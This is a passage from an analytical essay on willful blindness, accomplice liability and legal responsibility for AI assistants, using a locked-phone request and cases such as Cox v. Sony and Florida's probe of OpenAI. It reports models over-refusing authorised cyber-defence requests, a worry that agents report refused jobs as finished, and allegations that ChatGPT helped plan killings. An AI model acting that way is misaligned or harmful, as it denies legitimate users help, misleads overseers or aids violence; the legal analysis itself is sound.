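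Psychologists have found that people credit someone who chose to stay ignorant with more knowledge than someone who was ignorant by accident. Even children assume that a person who turns down easily available information must already know it. These findings support Kennedy's view that juries can manage without a special doctrine. They also mean jurors may overestimate how much a defendant knew, because people avoid information for other reasons too.

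### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Browning's main justification has become known as the *equal culpability thesis*. The argument that rests on it has three premises:

1. The law reserves some crimes for people who act knowingly because doing so shows a serious disregard for others.
2. Someone who suspects the truth, chooses not to check and goes ahead shows just as much disregard.
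3. Courts may treat equally culpable people alike, even when the statute requires knowledge.

If all three are true, a court may convict Jewell of knowing possession even if he didn't know.

For the second premise, Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, compares the willfully ignorant person with someone who does exactly the same thing in the same circumstances, except that he knows. The circumstances have to match because some people who act knowingly are not very culpable. Sarch imagines a secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into knowingly helping with a fraud. She is guilty, but an accountant who is slightly lazy about checking his clients may be just as culpable as she is, and it would be absurd to convict him of knowingly assisting fraud on that basis.

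Sarch thinks that even in this form the thesis is only sometimes true. His earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), bases a narrower version on a duty of reasonable investigation. Webster's summary in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law* is that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if he is culpable enough for failing to inform himself. A clear case is Sarch's car company executive, who suspects his managers of faking emissions tests, turns down an investigation to save money for a new headquarters, and orders his advisers never to mention the subject again.

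Some people have better reasons not to know. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Like Jewell, they deliberately avoid the truth to preserve deniability. Deborah Hellman argues in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) that lawyers and doctors can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether their clients or patients are telling the truth. On her account, chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. Her test seems to give the right result for the drug courier, who has no such justification, but much of the argument then becomes about what counts as a good reason.

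In their 1994 article *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, Husak and Callender reject the requirement of a high probability. They imagine a foreigner who pays two American tourists to each take a suitcase home. He tells them that one suitcase is empty, but won't say which one or discuss what is in the other. Each tourist has an even chance of carrying anything. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, the chance is one in three, so each tourist believes that his suitcase is probably empty. Husak and Callender still regard the tourist who turns out to have the drugs as willfully ignorant.

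One definition of willful blindness requires a suspicion based on good evidence rather than a high probability. The truth must also be available by reliable, quick and ordinary means, and the person must want to stay ignorant so that he has a defence if caught. Someone who doesn't check because he is lazy or incurious isn't willfully blind. Simons (2022) similarly describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive. Federal courts disagree about whether prosecutors must prove the motive, and Sarch would drop that requirement.

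Sarch agrees with Husak and Callender that section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code is too narrow, since a courier who thinks there is a 30% or 40% chance he is carrying drugs and deliberately avoids looking can be willfully ignorant. He also finds the section too broad. A courier who puts the chance at 60%, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant is merely reckless, but the Code treats him as knowing.

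Husak and Callender also object to the third premise, arguing that many willfully ignorant people don't know the fact in question in any reasonable sense of the word. Suppose that Smith and Jones have the same evidence that a gem is a diamond. Jones also has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he decides not to test the gem. His refusal gives him no more evidence than Smith has, so if Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. Convicting someone like Jones of a crime that requires knowledge punishes him for something the statute doesn't cover, however blameworthy he is. Sarch replies that legislatures could write the doctrine into their statutes. That would address the complaint about judges, but legislators would still have to decide which kinds of ignorance deserve the same punishment as knowledge.

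The diamond example also applies to an assistant. It may be at fault for not asking whose phone it is, but its failure to ask doesn't make the sender any more likely to be a snoop.

### The phone request

Neither the Code nor the Supreme Court defines "high probability" as a number, but 2% is far below it. If 2% of the people who send the bare phone request are malicious, an assistant that answers one of them isn't willfully blind, even if it could have asked a question first. It is closer to the child with the gift-wrapped package.

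A conversation can change that. In the earlier example, a user's mention of an ex raised the chance of malice from 2% to 38%. Suppose the user then asks how to keep her from noticing that anyone has been in the phone. If snoops who mention an ex ask this 20 times as often as legitimate users who mention one, the chance rises to about 92%, which is high enough to meet the doctrine's probability requirement. At 38%, whether the assistant counts as knowing depends on whose account is right. The Code would not treat it as knowing, but the risk is slightly higher than the one each of Husak and Callender's three tourists took.

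Deliberate avoidance is harder to identify. Jewell could have found out the truth by looking into the empty space in the trunk. An assistant can ask "Is this your phone?", a quick and ordinary question, but the answer isn't reliable because a snoop will say yes. Not asking therefore isn't strong evidence that the assistant, or anyone behind it, was avoiding the truth.

Avoidance would be easier to see in how a company builds its system. Suppose a developer trained a model never to ask about ownership because an honest answer would sometimes force it to refuse, or removed incriminating messages from a conversation before the model saw the latest one. The model would then resemble Pentalpha's lawyer, who gave his opinion without the one fact that mattered. Whose knowledge counts inside an AI company is a separate legal question. A developer might instead keep conversations apart to protect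 users' privacy, and on Hellman's account that ignorance would be excusable if the reason was good enough. *Deliberate Ignorance and the Law*, by Zamir and Yair, discusses how the law sometimes encourages people not to know things and sometimes discourages it.

Most of the unsafe answers that researchers have recorded look more like negligence or recklessness than willful blindness, which involves avoiding information. If a person behaved like the models in the OpenSafeIntent test, missing an obvious risk would be closer to negligence, and noticing it and carrying on would be closer to recklessness.

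### Severe harm at low probability

Some requests are worth refusing even though the sender is almost certainly innocent. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the assistant should help only when the chance of malice is below about 0.1%, and a 2% chance is 20 times that. The assistant should refuse, but it would be wrong to say that it effectively knew what the sender wanted, because its best guess is that the sender meant no harm.

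Recklessness is the better comparison because it has no fixed minimum probability. Under the Code, the test is whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. A surgeon can justify a dangerous operation if it is the patient's only hope, but firing a gun through the wall of a house for fun is unjustifiable even if the shot would probably miss everyone inside.

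This is similar to weighing the benefit of an answer against its expected harm, but a refusal policy can fail that calculation without being reckless. A developer who has thought about the risk and sets the threshold slightly too high has made a mistake, but hasn't grossly departed from how a law-abiding person would behave. If the developer never noticed a risk they should have noticed, they might be negligent but not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

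Sarch suggests that the probability needed for willful ignorance might fall as the potential harm rises. Lowering it from 60% to 40% may be reasonable, but a person who saw only a 2% chance could hardly be said to have almost known.

### When lawyers have to ask

Lawyers also get requests that an honest client and a criminal could word in the same way. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. Under the association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020), which covers work outside litigation, a lawyer must inquire further if the facts in front of her make it highly probable that a client wants to use her services for a crime or fraud. Consciously failing to inquire counts as knowing assistance. But she has no general duty to investigate every client, and clients are normally entitled to be believed.

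In two of the Association's examples, a lawyer in rural North Dakota gets a request to form a company that will buy a ranch. She doesn't need to question whether the deal is legitimate if a long-standing client asks, but she does if a stranger phones and says he has just won several million dollars in Las Vegas. His story is suspicious, but it hardly makes a crime highly probable. The Association notes that other duties, such as competence, can require a lawyer to inquire on less evidence, and that the likelihood and gravity of the harm are relevant. That makes sense, because a few questions burden an honest client much less than a refusal does.

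If the client won't provide the information, the lawyer ordinarily has to turn the work down. If she is still unsure after reasonable inquiries, she can usually give an otherwise trustworthy client the benefit of the doubt. A reasonable decision doesn't break the rules just because it later turns out to have been wrong.

The Association went further in 2023, when it amended its model rules to require lawyers to "inquire into and assess" the facts of every representation. The D.C. Bar Rules Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) reports that six jurisdictions have since adopted similar revisions. The committee proposed changing only the official comments on the D.C. rule, because it thought lawyers there already had the duty. Under its proposal, lawyers would always need to make a special inquiry when working for clients affiliated with a regime under US sanctions, but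 not for routine estate planning.

This way of matching scrutiny to risk comes from international efforts against money laundering, and banks follow it too. They identify ordinary customers and look more closely at higher-risk ones. Both professions have an advantage over an assistant because they can ask for documents and refuse to go on without them. An assistant can also ask sooner when the stakes are higher, but it can't expect the reply to settle as much.

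### A consistency test

The cases also suggest a test that doesn't require anyone to put a number on "high probability". *A listener who uses an inferred purpose to shape the help may not ignore that purpose when deciding whether to help.*

Suppose a user never says whose phone it is, but mentions that its owner is a light sleeper and charges it beside the bed. If the assistant recommends a silent method and explains how to leave no trace, it has plainly worked out that the owner isn't supposed to know. It can't then claim that the request was too vague to judge, just as a corrupt officer who has pocketed fifty dollars can't claim that he never understood the driver's hint.

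The test requires the assistant to use the same estimate of the requester's intent when it decides whether to answer and when it writes the answer. It can still answer when it suspects something. For example, an assistant might put the chance of snooping at 1%, add a line about the law on reading other people's messages, and answer because the benefit to everyone else outweighs the harm. It fails the test if it writes the answer for someone who is 92% likely to be snooping but justifies answering with the 2% chance that applies to a stranger.

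A reviewer can apply this test to a transcript without finding out who the user was, by looking for details that would help only on the harmful reading. But an assistant can pass by ignoring every hint. If it disregards the light sleeper and gives the standard instructions, nothing in its answer shows that it used the clue, although it may have been wrong to answer at all. So the test can expose an assistant that understands hints only when that is convenient, but passing it doesn't show good judgement.

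### Blame afterwards and decisions beforehand

The most serious objection to applying willful blindness to an assistant is that courts use it to assign blame after the fact, while an assistant has to decide beforehand. When a court considers a courier's state of mind, everybody knows there were drugs in the car, and couriers who took the same chance but had no drugs are not on trial. An assistant gives the same answer to everyone who sends similar messages, whatever their intent. Anyone who reads a stalker's chat log afterwards will find clues in it, but if 2% of the users making such requests are stalkers, 49 legitimate users may have written much the same thing for every stalker who did.

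The doctrine also leaves out most of what an assistant needs to weigh, including whether to ask or refuse, and the legitimate users who would go without help if it refused. Jewell could have avoided blame by searching the car properly and finding the drugs, or by turning down the job as his friend did, and the court didn't need to decide which was better. It also didn't need to consider honest drivers who would lose something if nobody agreed to drive a stranger's car.

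The rules for lawyers partly resolve this objection by turning a standard of blame into instructions a lawyer can follow in advance: ask when the facts are suspicious enough, decline if the client won't explain, and otherwise go ahead. But they mostly leave the lawyer free to proceed with a request that has a 2% chance of malice and no other warning signs, and answering it may be unwise even if it doesn't count as willful blindness.

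Under a doctrine that depends on suspicion, people can also benefit from never becoming suspicious. A developer that builds a good detector will learn that some conversations are 92% likely to be malicious and will have to act on it, while a competitor that never builds one can say it had no particular reason to suspect anybody. Sarch would reduce that advantage by letting courts treat some repeated, reckless failures to find out as knowledge, even when the person wasn't trying to stay ignorant.

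## When the law holds a helper responsible for someone else's crime

US criminal law usually treats a helper as an accomplice only if the helper meant the crime to succeed. A developer therefore wouldn't necessarily share a user's guilt if its assistant explained how to open his ex's phone, even if the developer knew he was snooping or deliberately avoided knowing. Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but a helper can have knowledge without the required intent. For example, a shopkeeper can know exactly what a customer is planning and not care whether it works.

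### What an accomplice has to intend

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that to aid and abet a federal crime, a helper must do something to further the crime and intend to make it easier to commit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes that intent as a purpose of seeing the crime succeed.

Juries often have to infer that purpose from what the helper knew and did. Rosemond took part in a drug deal in which somebody fired a gun. The Court reasoned that a person who actively joins a crime, knowing its full scope in advance, intends all of it. But it left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. An assistant that answers a snoop is more like the shop owner than like a partner in a drug deal.

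*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes a 1911 opinion about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*. The justices noted that a liquor seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's illegal plans wasn't enough to connect him with them. The film company still lost because it had advertised the film for the showings that infringed the copyright.

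Some states also punish helpers who have no such purpose. In New York, a person commits the lesser offence of criminal facilitation if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends a crime, provides the means or opportunity, and does in fact help that person commit a felony. Whether he has that belief depends on his posterior probability that the requester is malicious. A human clerk would have it if he put the chance of malice at 92%, but not at 2%.

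### Services that criminals also use

In January 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that makes people who aid and abet certain terrorist attacks liable for damages. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its material to people likely to be interested.

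The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), even assuming those allegations were true. As Just Security explains, the statute required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and providing generic services that bad actors later misuse doesn't meet that standard. The algorithms had matched ISIS videos to viewers the same way they matched everything else. The Court also observed that nobody would normally accuse a phone company of abetting a drug deal because its conference calls made the deal easier.

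The justices weighed how much the companies knew together with how directly they had helped. If the help was remote, a plaintiff needs stronger evidence that the helper meant to take part. The justices did not rule out liability where a business provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group could count as abetting an attack.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider with much more specific information. Cox Communications had received more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing copyrighted music, and had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but still held Cox liable. All nine Supreme Court justices then found that Cox was not liable.

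Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended customers to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. According to Ochoa, the opinion seems to reject a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, which held a provider liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

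Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the older test and applied it more narrowly than the appeals court had. Under her approach, a copyright owner could still argue that a provider was liable because it knew about one particular infringement and directly helped with it. The majority would also require inducement or a service tailored to infringement.

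*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't settle when a company is an accomplice to a crime or when it must pay for injuries caused by a defective product. *Taamneh* interpreted a civil statute, but the statute borrowed the idea of aiding and abetting from older law. Even so, the two decisions together make it hard to argue that a general service becomes complicit merely because its owner knows some customers misuse it.

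### Backpage and FedEx

Two criminal prosecutions better illustrate when a service becomes purposeful help. In 2018, the US Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified advertising site, and charged seven people involved in running it. One of the statutes it used requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, in this case prostitution.

According to Just Security, prosecutors said that Backpage staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and taught advertisers how to reword their offers to get past moderation. This is like teaching customers to send the bare request in the phone example. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others on at least some charges.

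Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They alleged that the company kept shipping despite repeated warnings from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), other officials and members of Congress, and even after it learned that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. FedEx had carried those parcels like any others. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two DEA agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop.

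Just Security draws three considerations from the contrast, which the table applies to both companies.

| Consideration | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed was the help? | Edited individual advertisements and coached advertisers | Carried parcels |
| Who benefited from it? | Mainly people selling illegal services | Every customer, in the same way |
| Was the business built around the crime? | Designed features to profit from prostitution advertisements | Pharmacy parcels were a small part of a delivery business |

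These questions are useful, but they aren't a legal test. The FedEx judge never ruled on the company's intent, and the government didn't explain why it dropped the case. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so carrying parcels for everyone on equal terms didn't spare every carrier from paying.

In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told developers that those who build neutral tools without criminal intent generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral". His speech about federal charging policy doesn't bind later administrations or state prosecutors.

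### An answer compared with an internet connection

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejects the comparison between chatbots and neutral tools. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes his statement that "AI is not a silent tool." He then described a chatbot that chooses the time and place and walks someone through the plan.

He is right about the kind of help. Cox only carried data, whereas an assistant writes its answer for the person who asked. If the assistant recommends a silent method because the phone's owner is a light sleeper, its help is as detailed as Backpage's editing and useful mainly to someone snooping. Giving the standard instructions for a locked phone is more like FedEx delivering a parcel, because owners get the same instructions.

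Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a more extreme case, a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. If ChatGPT did write such a plan, it is hard to think of a legitimate user who would have found it equally useful.

But the majority in *Cox* was concerned with what the provider had built and promoted, and a personalised answer doesn't make an assistant a service tailored to crime. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for homework and recipes has overwhelmingly lawful uses. If courts applied the same rule to crimes, a developer would probably escape liability unless it had encouraged the criminal use. A company that sold a phone-unlocking assistant to people who suspected their partners of cheating, and advertised it as a way to catch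 them, would be in a much weaker position.

The approach in *Taamneh* leaves more to argue about. A plan for a particular attack is much more closely connected to that attack than a recruitment video is, so a plaintiff might need less evidence of intent. But someone must still have taken part consciously, and a developer can reply that it trained the assistant to be helpful in general and that nobody at the company chose to help this user.

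### Whose knowledge counts

In the earlier example, a user's remarks about his ex raised the chance of snooping to 92%. The model might register this internally, a monitoring program might flag the chat, or an employee might read it. Lawyers would treat these three cases very differently.

Criminal law is concerned with the state of mind of a person or a company, and a pattern of activations in a model isn't an employee's belief. This is true even when the model registers that a request is harmful and answers it anyway, though a prosecutor might say that the company's product knew. The pattern could still be useful as evidence. If engineers had found it in tests and understood what it meant, the prosecutor could point to what they knew.

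A court could hold a company criminally liable for its model's acts by treating the model like an employee. Since a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates, American companies have been criminally liable for an employee's acts if the employee was doing the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Just Security expects similar liability for the acts of AI agents to become increasingly likely. A court would first have to decide what counts as a model's job and whether a model can intend to benefit anyone.

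In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the airline took reasonable care. The tribunal therefore didn't need to make a finding about the chatbot's knowledge, and the ruling offers little guidance on complicity.

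A flag from a monitor is better evidence of a company's knowledge, because the company installed the monitor to find things out. It may still not be enough, since only 28% of the people flagged in the earlier example were snoops. A flag raised after the assistant has answered can't show what anyone knew when it answered, but it is relevant to whether the company should have let the next answer through.

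Under copyright law, a website that hosts users' files can lose its legal protection if it knows that particular material infringes copyright, or knows of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't act quickly. As Ochoa explains, courts require knowledge of specific infringing activity because the statute doesn't oblige hosts to look for it. By analogy, a flag that identified one conversation and quoted the incriminating lines would be stronger evidence of knowledge than a report that 2% of phone requests were malicious. However, Congress has not written a similar rule for chatbots and crime.

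A company's knowledge is easiest to establish when an employee reads the chat, concludes that the user is stalking his ex, and lets the assistant keep helping him. Companies often divide such information among several people, which can make it harder to say that anyone knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew, but other courts have been warier of doing so. Even where a court allows it, combining employees' knowledge doesn't establish a purpose that none of them had.

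### Ignorance by design

A developer could try to prevent such evidence from existing. It might train its model to answer the literal question and disregard clues about purpose, or store conversations and forbid anyone to search them for signs of crime. Critics could call this *contrived ignorance*, the term Luban used for lawyers who avoid asking clients whether they committed the crime. They would argue that the developer expects some users to be dangerous and has deliberately arranged not to find out which ones.

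The argument is strongest when the developer's own records show the motive. For example, an email proposing to switch off a working monitor because its alerts would look bad in court would be good evidence of the deliberate avoidance that willful blindness requires. Prosecutors made a similar argument against Backpage, alleging that it had capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

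Privacy is a good reason for developers not to search every conversation for possible crimes. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and such a search would expose all of them to find a few crimes. Privacy may also justify limits on who reads the logs and how long the company keeps them. It is a much less convincing reason to make the model ignore what a user has just told it, since the model can use that information in the same conversation without exposing it to anyone else.

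Scale is a weaker excuse. Software can scan the conversations of a billion people, even though no company's staff could read them all, and developers already run automated monitors. Software makes mistakes, and someone has to check what it finds. A developer could reasonably scan only for the gravest harms, such as planned killings, and ignore locked phones.

The developer's best reply is that it hasn't avoided any specific fact. Pentalpha, the company that copied the deep fryer, withheld a specific fact from a lawyer. A developer that doesn't search its logs knows that some users are planning crimes, but it has no particular reason to suspect any one of them. *Taamneh* also suggests that general awareness of misuse is not enough for aiding-and-abetting liability. This reply fails once a monitor has flagged a user, or somebody has reported him, and the company decides not to look at his account.

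Even if the critics are right that the developer should count as knowing, they would still have to show that it meant to help. Contrived ignorance therefore matters more under laws that don't require such a purpose.

One of these is the law of recklessness, which can make a company guilty for its own conduct rather than as an accomplice. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, alleging that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

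People repeatedly warned Marjorie Knoller, a California dog owner, about her two large dogs, which had been out of control or threatening about 30 times before they killed a neighbour. In her case, the state's highest court held that someone who knowingly endangers another person's life can be guilty of murder without intending to kill. Just Security suggests that a developer might face comparable charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards. Refusing to read the warnings probably wouldn't help the developer's legal position.

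### The Florida State University cases

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured five others at Florida State University. Prosecutors later reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting. In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

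According to the announcement, Florida can treat anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who is as responsible as the perpetrator. The announcement does not mention that the helper must also have intended the crime. Florida's standard jury instruction requires conscious intent that the crime be committed, so a person who gave the same answers as ChatGPT without that intent shouldn't be convicted. ChatGPT isn't a person, and the investigation is into whether OpenAI is criminally responsible.

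The state's subpoena suggests investigators are interested in what people at the company knew and did. The state demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change. It also asked for charts of senior managers and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show whether the company had a procedure for dangerous conversations and whether staff followed it. They seem less likely to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to succeed.

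Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT negligently, misrepresented its safety, failed to warn the public and created a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). None of these claims requires the state to prove that OpenAI meant to help a killer. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether the claims were true (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

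On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) identifies the court as part of Florida's 10th Judicial Circuit. Much of his motion concerns other matters, including children's privacy and AI agents that broke into computer systems. OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

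People affected by the shooting have brought their own cases in federal court. One survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

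OpenAI could argue that the danger was unforeseeable or that it had no duty to warn, and these are separate defences. A company can be negligent about a danger it didn't know of but should have foreseen, so a judge may need to consider what the conversations revealed at the time and what a careful company would have noticed. If OpenAI had no duty to warn, it could win on the failure-to-warn claim even if the danger was foreseeable.

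In October, the widow of a man killed in the attack argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Even if the First Amendment doesn't protect what ChatGPT wrote, she will still have to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that its fault contributed to her husband's death.

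| Proceeding | Apparent position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation of OpenAI | Open when last reported in September, with no charges reported since |
| Florida's civil suit | In state court, with no reported ruling on the injunction |
| Federal suits over the shooting | No reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |

The claims about what ChatGPT did for the gunman are still allegations. No court appears to have decided whether its answers helped him or whether OpenAI could have recognised what he was planning.

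On 8 September, Uthmeier also proposed a law that would make a company liable if an AI product it owns, controls or distributes participates in a crime. According to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026), the law would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or a suspension of their activities in the state. Unless Florida calls a special session, legislators won't consider a bill before March 2027.

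The law's effect would depend on what "participates" covers, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office didn't release the full text with the announcement. A company could be guilty without knowing or intending anything if the word covers any answer that a criminal finds useful. If it covers only help that the company meant to give, the law may add little to the existing rule on accomplices.

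A broad version would also change which requests are worth answering, at least for the company. In the phone example, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100 meant refusing once more than about 1% of requests were malicious. If the company counted both amounts as its own and also expected to pay 900 in penalties for each snoop it helped, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%. It would refuse bare requests even when only 0.5% of them were malicious. Owners locked out of their phones would not get the instructions, and the proposal, as announced, includes no penalty for refusing them.

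## Deciding by wording, by purpose or by content

Penalties can make a company refuse more often, but they don't determine which requests its assistant should refuse. The developer still has to choose whether the assistant decides by wording, purpose or content. An assistant that decides by wording refuses requests that sound like an attack. One that decides by purpose refuses people who probably mean harm, whatever words they use. One that decides by content considers what the answer would let anybody do, regardless of who is asking.

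These grounds lead to different decisions about the locked phone.

| Request | By wording | By purpose | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I get into my ex's phone? I want to read her messages." | Answer | Refuse | Depends on the steps |
| "How do I get into a locked phone?" | Answer | Depends on the base rate | Depends on the steps |
| "I forgot the code to my own phone. How do I get in?" | Answer | Probably answer | Depends on the steps |
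| "How do I bypass the lock on my own phone?" | Refuse | Probably answer | Depends on the steps |

The wording column shows what a crude filter that looks for words such as "bypass" would decide. The filter blocks an owner who uses such a word but lets through a snoop who admits in everyday English that he is snooping. The content column has the same entry in every row because the same steps would answer all four requests.

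### Requests that sound like attacks

Trained models can behave a little like that filter, even though nobody would design an assistant around it. Computer security is a good place to look for the problem, because network defenders have to discuss the same things as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so every refusal was a mistake.

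Counting vague and deflecting answers as refusals, the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the tasks, because the students were writing about whatever they had to do at the time. Refusal rates ranged from 43.8% for hardening a system against attack to zero for reading logs.

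Individual words can't explain most of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about one request in 20 contained a listed attack word, and that roughly seven refusals in eight were of requests without one. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authority scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have been reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is harder for an honest user to fix than a single word.

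The models refused more often when students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests with phrases like "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of those without, and half of the requests that combined such a phrase with an attack word. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They resubmitted only refused requests, so the rate could not have risen, and ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the drop.

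Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate claims of authority with people trying to trick them. The second reaction may be rational. Only about 6% of the students' requests seem to have mentioned their authority. If attackers claim authority more often than that, the claim is evidence of malice, even though defenders who make it are telling the truth. The competition data contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show whether attackers do this or how many of them the same caution would have stopped.

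An attacker who is refused can drop the alarming phrases or switch to a model without safety training. A defender can also reword her request, but she may have only minutes to stop an intrusion, and it is hard to ask about malware without describing it. Campbell and colleagues worry most about automated defensive agents, which may not rephrase at all and could report a job as finished even though a refusal has left the system exposed.

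### When users reveal their purpose

A user's stated purpose is much better evidence when it counts against him. The man who admits that he wants to read his ex's messages won't get the instructions if the assistant acts on what he says, so hardly anyone with an innocent purpose would pretend to have a guilty one. That is why the blunt request raised the chance of malice from 2% to about 91% in the earlier example. The story about the forgotten code is much weaker evidence because telling it can get the user some help.

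Refusing people who confess also does very little harm to legitimate users, because so few of them send the blunt request. The assistant therefore loses almost nothing by refusing the man, even though he can start again and leave out his ex. There is also something wrong with knowingly helping a stalker, even if he could have got the same help by lying.

The case for refusing is weaker when the assistant has to infer a user's intent than when the user reveals it. The user who wants a silent method because the phone's owner is a light sleeper has nearly confessed. But a passing mention of an ex raised the chance of malice only to 38%, so most of the people an assistant refused on that basis would be innocent.

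Giving weight to good reasons can put honest people at a disadvantage. An owner who doesn't know that a reason helps may ask without giving one, and get less help than a snoop who has made up a story.

Suspicion can also hurt people. Someone who wants the photographs from her dead father's phone may feel insulted when an assistant treats her as a possible thief. The help threshold in the phone example left out this harm because it gave refusal a value of zero. If the insult to a legitimate user were as bad as losing the help, the threshold would rise from about 1% to just under 2%. The assistant would still refuse everyone if 2% of them were malicious, but that share would be barely above the threshold.

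To guess a requester's purpose well, an assistant may also have to use what the person told it for other reasons. Suppose a woman talks to an assistant about her divorce in March, and in May asks how to get into a locked phone. An assistant that remembered the first conversation might guess her purpose more accurately by connecting the two. But she mentioned the divorce to get advice, and she could reasonably feel betrayed if the assistant used it to decide that she was probably spying on her husband. People who expect that will tell assistants less and leave out things the assistants need to know to help them.

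I think these objections apply mostly to guessing a requester's intent. If a man volunteers that he wants to read his ex's messages, nobody has misjudged him or spied on him.

### Breaking a rule and doing wrong

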